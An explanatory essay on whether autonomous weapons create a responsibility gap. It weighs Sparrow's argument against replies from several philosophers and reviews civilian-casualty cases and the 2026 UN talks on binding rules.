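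Sparrow accepts that the programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but thinks they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. If the weapon learns, it may make choices that the programmers could not predict or control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as with artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells sometimes land off target, and she is responsible for the people they hit. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But autonomous weapons are attractive because they are supposed to choose targets well. Sparrow thinks that if the machine really chooses, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for a choice she didn't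 control.

Sparrow thinks we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, deprive it of oil or destroy it, but this would not satisfy a victim's relatives if the robot could not suffer. If engineers built a robot whose suffering mattered as much as a person's, its death would matter as much too, and the army would gain nothing by sending it in place of a soldier.

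Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can make decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The adults who send children into battle don't fully control them, so he thinks child soldiers can kill civilians without anyone being responsible. An army could still insist that the officer take responsibility for an autonomous weapon, but that would be unfair to her, and not insisting would be unfair to the people the weapon killed.

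### The people who send the weapon

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around Uganda and armed them. He and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children committed. Kony wanted people to die, but Simpson and Müller think responsibility doesn't require malice. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets her drive off alone is negligent and responsible for what happens.

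By the same reasoning, an autonomous aircraft that might kill prisoners to avoid guarding them is no more fit to fight than a child is. If the officers had reason to suspect this, they are to blame for sending it. If they had no reason to, because the aircraft had behaved well through years of tests, they are more like a colonel whose best sergeant suddenly murders a prisoner. The colonel isn't to blame, but the sergeant is. The aircraft can't be blamed, so if it kills a prisoner, no one is to blame.

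Sparrow's argument therefore needs a failure that nobody had reason to foresee. The same weapon can't keep failing unforeseeably, because an officer who sends the aircraft out again after one massacre knows what it may do.

### Command responsibility and its limits

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander is guilty of crimes her troops commit only if they were under her effective control and she knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to. She must also have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or to get the offenders prosecuted.

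These rules don't fit an autonomous weapon well. They make a commander answer for somebody else's crime, and a machine can't commit one, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. Even if courts treated the aircraft as a subordinate, a commander who had no reason to expect the attack would not be guilty. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who study the ethics of digital technology, add that a junior officer may understand a weapon's risks better than the general who approves its use, and that information tends to lose detail as it moves up the chain of command.

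A commander can also commit a crime of her own, for instance by launching a weapon she knows can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so careless people may escape prosecution even when no AI is involved. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for a building the Taliban had seized. The United States disciplined 16 people but prosecuted no one for a war crime, on the grounds that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

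The families of the dead can reasonably object that the people at fault got off too lightly. Autonomous weapons could make this more common by giving careless officers another excuse. But that would be a reason to change the law on carelessness, and changing it would do nothing about deaths for which no one was at fault. Governments also have duties that don't depend on convicting anyone. A state whose forces violate the laws of war is liable to pay compensation, and it can hardly avoid that liability by saying that a machine chose the target.

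### A gamble with other people's lives

Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people could accept responsibility for autonomous weapons in advance. Someone who designs, develops or uses such a weapon would agree to answer for whatever it does, including things nobody could foresee. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". This person hopes the weapon will do only what she intends, but if it doesn't, she accepts blame as a judgement on her own character.

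Nobody can order her to make this gamble, and it doesn't come with her rank. She also has to understand what she is agreeing to. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore recommend that armed forces buy systems that people can interpret, record how engineers developed them, and set up ways to make amends for mistakes.

They allow the gamble only for weapons that armies use without meaning to kill, such as those that disable equipment. With lethal weapons, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that someone will kill them intentionally, not because a gamble went wrong.

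It is hard to justify drawing the line at weapons meant to kill. Other weapons sometimes kill too, and Taddeo and Blanchard accept this if armies reduce the risk as far as they can. Suppose that one use in 10,000 of a weapon for disabling vehicles kills a bystander, and that a lethal weapon kills bystanders just as rarely. An officer who uses either weapon imposes the same risk on bystanders, and an artillery officer imposes a similar one whenever she fires near a town.

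Kiener's dilemma also applies, since volunteering can't make the officer blameworthy if the risk was acceptable. But she can take on a duty to explain the attack, face an inquiry and perhaps resign. That might still be useful, because a general who expected to have to resign over a massacre would probably ask harder questions before approving the weapon.

### Do the rules of war require someone to be responsible?

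Finding a responsible person matters less if Sparrow is wrong that a just war requires one. Königs tests Sparrow's claim against three widely accepted principles. Discrimination means that armies may intentionally attack only military targets. Proportionality means that the harm they foresee but don't intend must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity means that they must use the least harmful means they can.

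Sparrow thinks that the principles of discrimination, proportionality and necessity can't apply unless we can say who is responsible for an attack. Königs replies that an attack can meet or violate them whether or not anyone is responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bridge that the enemy is using, harms few civilians, and uses the least harmful means available. The attack complies with all three principles even if nobody is responsible for it. If the weapon bombed a market instead, it would violate discrimination even if an officer were to blame.

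This is convincing for discrimination, but less so for proportionality, which requires someone to foresee the harm. Software may be able to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, but how many deaths would be justified to destroy a bridge is a moral judgement that depends on what the army is trying to achieve. If an officer makes that judgement before launching the weapon, the officer is accountable for it, as with an ordinary missile. But a weapon that searches for targets over several days may destroy a bridge that no officer considered.

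Proportionality therefore somewhat supports the narrow version of the intrinsic-cost claim, that the cost arises only when no accountable person made the decision. It is a reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search. It does not support the broad version, because an officer can weigh the bridge against civilian lives, decide well, and not be to blame for the deaths that follow.

Sparrow also suggests that responsibility might be a separate, fourth principle. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made a similar claim in 1977, though Königs thinks Walzer offered little support for it. Sparrow supports it mainly by arguing that we owe our enemies respect, to which Königs objected that the message an army sends matters less than a life.

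### What soldiers agree to

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for an objection to autonomous weapons that would apply even to a flawless one. They say that if a weapon never made a mistake, it would be mysterious why it mattered that nobody would be accountable for one.

Skerker and colleagues start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war are morally equal, in that each may attack the other whichever side has the better cause. They explain this as an implicit exchange. A soldier gives up her right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and in return she may attack them. But she can give up this right only to someone capable of having duties towards her. Having duties requires understanding what a life is worth, not just following rules. People get this understanding partly from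 valuing their own lives and knowing that they will die.

Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could have this understanding. If it can't, soldiers haven't given it permission to kill them, and an officer who sends it against them breaks the terms of the exchange. Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to an accountant who passes a client's confidential papers to another firm. They would object in the same way to an army of trained dogs or of children.

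One reply is that a weapon able to follow the rules of war must be a moral agent, while one that can't is only a tool, like a rifle. Skerker and colleagues answer by distinguishing three kinds of mistake a soldier can make: he may take a camera for a gun, aim badly because he is tired, or know all the facts and still make the wrong moral judgement. A machine with no grasp of morality might still follow the rules better than people do, by rarely misreading a scene or missing its target.

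The comparison with the accountant also suggests a reply to the objection. A client can agree to let her accountant use another firm, and soldiers could agree to let enemy officers use machines. They might have good reason to if the machines were better at noticing white flags. The soldiers would be giving permission to the officer, so nobody would be giving up a right to a machine. Skerker and colleagues deny that the officer counts as the attacker when the machine selects the target, but soldiers could agree to be exposed to the machine without settling that question.

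Skerker and colleagues think their argument explains what is right in Sparrow's worry about responsibility, but it seems to remove the worry. On their view, a soldier wounded by a machine can reasonably resent the officer who sent it, so someone is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. If they are right, using the machine wrongs the soldier, but that doesn't show that her injury would be worse if nobody were blameworthy for it. They also leave open whether their objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save.

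### How much risk is tolerable

Simpson and Müller think the main moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and they begin with the example of a bridge. If it is built for vehicles of up to five tons and collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame. But if it collapses because of a rainstorm expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame. Making every bridge strong enough for such storms would take money that could do more good elsewhere.

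Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, governments would set the level, manufacturers would have to meet it, and officers would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled their duties and the weapon still killed a civilian, her death would be tragic and would transgress her rights, but nobody would be blameworthy. Simpson and Müller think using the weapon could still be permissible, and that it might be right to make someone pay compensation.

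Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. One objection is that the weapon moves danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example. Suppose 20 million people each have a one-in-500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11, but only by making one million people five times less safe, and those people could reasonably object. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest. About ten people would die, and everyone would be safer, though some would gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think sufficiently accurate weapons would be like the second policy, with the army's own soldiers gaining most and enemy civilians gaining something.

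Whether robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers depends on how often the army fights. Simpson and Müller admit that robots might make governments readier to go to war, and regard this as a serious objection. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a raid and robots five, the robots look better. But a government that risks none of its own troops might order three raids instead of one, and 15 civilians would die. Simpson and Müller's first condition therefore has to cover the whole war.

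### Civilian deaths in recent wars

Autonomous weapons are already in use. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them as a "battlefield reality" in the war between Russia and Ukraine. But there seem to be no public figures comparing their record with what people would have done in the same places, as Waymo's figures do for its cars. Armies don't usually publish how often a weapon selected its own target, and investigators often can't tell from the wreckage whether one did.

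UN experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops the year before. These drones can attack without a link to an operator. The report did not establish that any of them had killed someone while operating on its own.

The evidence about AI-assisted targeting is more detailed but disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, but an officer might spend only 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though it isn't known how many of them the army attacked. The officers also said commanders had allowed the deaths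 of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently.

If Abraham's sources are right, the software put some people in danger by mistake, but army personnel decided how many bystanders could be killed and how little time to spend checking targets. Those who made these decisions are accountable for them, and some may well be blameworthy. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can increase the number of attacks than that it leaves nobody to blame. A system that made fewer mistakes per target than human analysts could still cause more civilian deaths if it supplied ten times as many targets.

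Human control doesn't guarantee much protection either. UN monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, although the drones' pilots can usually watch their targets on live video. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military had followed the wrong man's car for hours. An Air Force investigation called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law. If that was right, no one was to blame for the deaths, even though people made every decision.

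These failures make it plausible that machines could do better in some circumstances, but they don't show that any existing weapon does. Simpson and Müller think their conditions are easiest to meet in the air, under water and in nearly uninhabited places, and against vehicles with a distinctive shape, such as tanks. The claim that machines would make few mistakes is most credible in these settings, but they also have fewer civilians to save. The claim is weakest in cities, where armies most need weapons that kill fewer civilians.

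### The talks in Geneva

Human Rights Watch used a version of Sparrow's argument in a 2012 report calling for a ban on these weapons. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, which aren't legally binding. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines, and armed forces must operate new weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

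Pressure for binding rules on autonomous weapons grew in 2026. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a treaty. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they pointed out that even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the experts' final report was much weaker than earlier drafts, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

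The countries met again in Geneva in November. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They didn't get a mandate to negotiate one, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia. The conference decided instead that the experts would go on drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

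The 2019 principles call for an accountable decision-maker, but they don't imply that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. The Red Cross (ICRC) made a similar demand for "meaningful human control over the use of force" during the November conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Since 2021 it has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users can't predict, and for limits on where armies may use the rest, for how long and against what targets.

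Limits like these would address much of Sparrow's worry. An officer who sent a weapon to patrol a stretch of sea for an hour could judge beforehand what it was likely to hit, and she would be blameworthy if she judged badly. If it sank a fishing boat despite her care, nobody might be to blame, but the crew's families would know who had sent it and could demand her reasons.
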